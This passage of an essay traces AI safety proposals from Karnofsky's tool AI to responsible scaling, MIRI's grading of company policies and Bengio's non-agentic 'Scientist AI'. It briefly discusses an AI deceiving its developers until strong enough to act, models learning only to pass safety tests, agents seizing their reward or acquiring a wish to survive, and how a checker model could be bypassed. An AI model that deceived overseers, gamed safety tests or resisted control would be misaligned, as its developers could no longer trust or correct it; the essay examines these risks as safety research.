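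This argument also has limits. Karnofsky had thought about restraining people well before 2023, and his 2024 threshold for automated AI research shows that he still worried about an AI's own goals. But restraining people went from a few words in 2012, about a problem that the tool-AI design could not solve, to most of the proposal in 2024.

The two proposals share Karnofsky's view of how people should learn to handle AI, but he had changed his mind about what they most needed to restrain. Someone can accept the 2024 proposal while rejecting tool AI entirely. People who still believe in tool AI may also find that the 2024 proposal ignores the distinction they consider most important.

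### What MIRI made of responsible scaling

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), written by Nate Soares with contributions from Matthew Gray, assessed six of the replies. MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticized in 2012, published it on the eve of the summit.

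Soares wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical work towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. He still welcomed the fact that companies had begun to name conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. He would have given all six companies' policies an F, but he ranked Anthropic's slightly above OpenAI's, because Anthropic seemed to take the higher safety levels more seriously, and put Meta's last.

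Gray considered Anthropic and OpenAI about equal, and warned that the written answers gave readers little to compare. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another $20,000, and he asked whether the difference mattered. He thought a serious assessment would have to look at what the companies had actually done.

Soares wanted to reverse the default. He would have been much less worried if developers had promised not to scale further unless they really needed to, and had listed what would show the need. This is still an if-then commitment, but meeting the condition starts the scaling instead of stopping it. A commenter under *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, the LessWrong copy of the post, agreed that the burden of proof had to shift. In this respect Soares was closer to Karnofsky's 2012 position than the Carnegie proposal was, although Soares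 wanted proof before anyone built a more capable AI, and Karnofsky had wanted it before anyone let an AI act.

He also asked what would happen if tests began to show danger, the leading companies said they could not safely continue, and small research groups were not far behind. Under Karnofsky's escape clause, the leading company might then carry on. Soares wanted governments to prepare for that day, and in the meantime to do the following:

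- limit the computing power and the abilities of the companies' models;
- centralize and monitor the supply of chips, and stop the development of better ones indefinitely;
- have independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company creates, so that nobody has to take its word.

In principle, he thought, a company should pay the people it puts at risk a premium based on that estimate.

He left AI alignment research off this list. He had only faint hope that alignment would prove tractable in the coming decades, and he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. This was a remarkable position for an organization that had argued since 2001 for getting an AI's goals right. He accepted Karnofsky's doubt that anyone would have a trustworthy theory in time, but kept the Institute's belief that only such a theory would suffice. In 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected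 giving up the technology because there was no "we" to carry out the decision. By 2023 his colleague was asking governments to carry it out together.

Karnofsky and the other side of the old dispute had thus both come to want developers restrained, though they disagreed about how much restraint was enough. The grades are a weak argument, since anyone who believes that every advance is unacceptable must fail a policy that permits one. The question about small groups close behind the leaders is harder to dismiss, because even someone who thinks the policies are otherwise sensible would worry about it.

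Arguing from the same point of view, a commenter under *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* asked more specifically which safeguards were supposed to deal with an AI that deceives its developers until it is strong enough to act. He feared that such policies would drive companies to make AIs that only *seem* less dangerous. A company that retrains a model whenever it fails a safety test may end up with a safe model or with one that has only learned to pass the test. This problem is serious for thresholds that concern the AI's own goals, but less so for the weapons threshold, because a separate filter can block dangerous requests even if the company misjudges the model's character.

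### Scientist AI, an AI that does not act

Some researchers still want what Karnofsky wanted in 2012. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals in it. Yoshua Bengio also signed the 2023 paper that called for if-then commitments, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches. The 2025 paper describes a research plan, not a working system. It cites earlier work on oracle AI as its forerunner but does not cite Karnofsky. That work includes a 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which Karnofsky criticized at the time for assuming that an oracle must be an agent in a box.

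The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory *T* receives a weight proportional to

P(*T*) × P(data | *T*).

The first factor is larger for shorter theories, and the second is larger for theories that fit the data better. To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories according to their weights instead of relying on the best one. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and put the chance that some action will cause a disaster at 1%, 5% and 90%. The best theory alone gives 1%, but the average is

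0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 11%.

A cautious person would want to know the second figure, and a system that had settled on its favourite theory would not provide it.

AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about, also favours short explanations of what it observes. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, whereas the Scientist AI stops at the prediction. The Scientist AI also differs from Karnofsky's tool, which searches for the plan that scores best. It mostly estimates how likely an answer is to be true, and people have to decide what to do. It can suggest experiments, favouring those that would best help researchers work out which theory is right, but people would carry them out.

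Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Removing any one of them should prevent most losses of control. They would keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and try to train it so that it never develops goals. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a hidden plan hard to sustain.

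The Scientist AI proposal argues that the usual ways of training AI agents make them dangerous. An agent trained by reward may seize control of the reward, and one trained to imitate people may pick up their dishonesty and their wish to survive. The Scientist AI is supposed to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to assess separately whether it is true, so that it could understand dishonest people without learning to lie.

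They also expect more computing power to make it safer, because its training has a single correct solution and a larger computer should get closer to that solution. But this guarantee holds only in the limit. Any real system will give approximate answers, and its developers will have to estimate how large those errors are.

The design answers one of Yudkowsky's old objections, the oracle that cures a patient by persuading him to kill himself. Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever read the prediction, so the system gains nothing by choosing words that make it come true. This works, but the prediction may not hold once people read it. For example, a forecast of a bank run that assumes nobody will see it may be no guide to what depositors will do after newspapers publish it.

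The main objection, which Tallinn made in 2011, is that a short loop of questions and actions turns such a system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede this and add that a user might do it without meaning to. They would have a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the chance of harm was too high. The same check could block dangerous actions by ordinary agents, in which case the Scientist AI would be the kind of safeguard that an if-then commitment might require. But the checker has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and a user who has stolen the system can leave the checker out.

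Bengio and colleagues therefore accept that technical measures will not be enough, and call for security around the system, laws and international treaties. Competition makes this more urgent, because competing companies and countries tend to favour the AIs that can do the most by themselves. They hope that governments will agree on limits more easily if countries can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. How much more easily depends on how much people would have to give up, which nobody can measure until somebody builds a Scientist AI and compares it with the agents already on sale.
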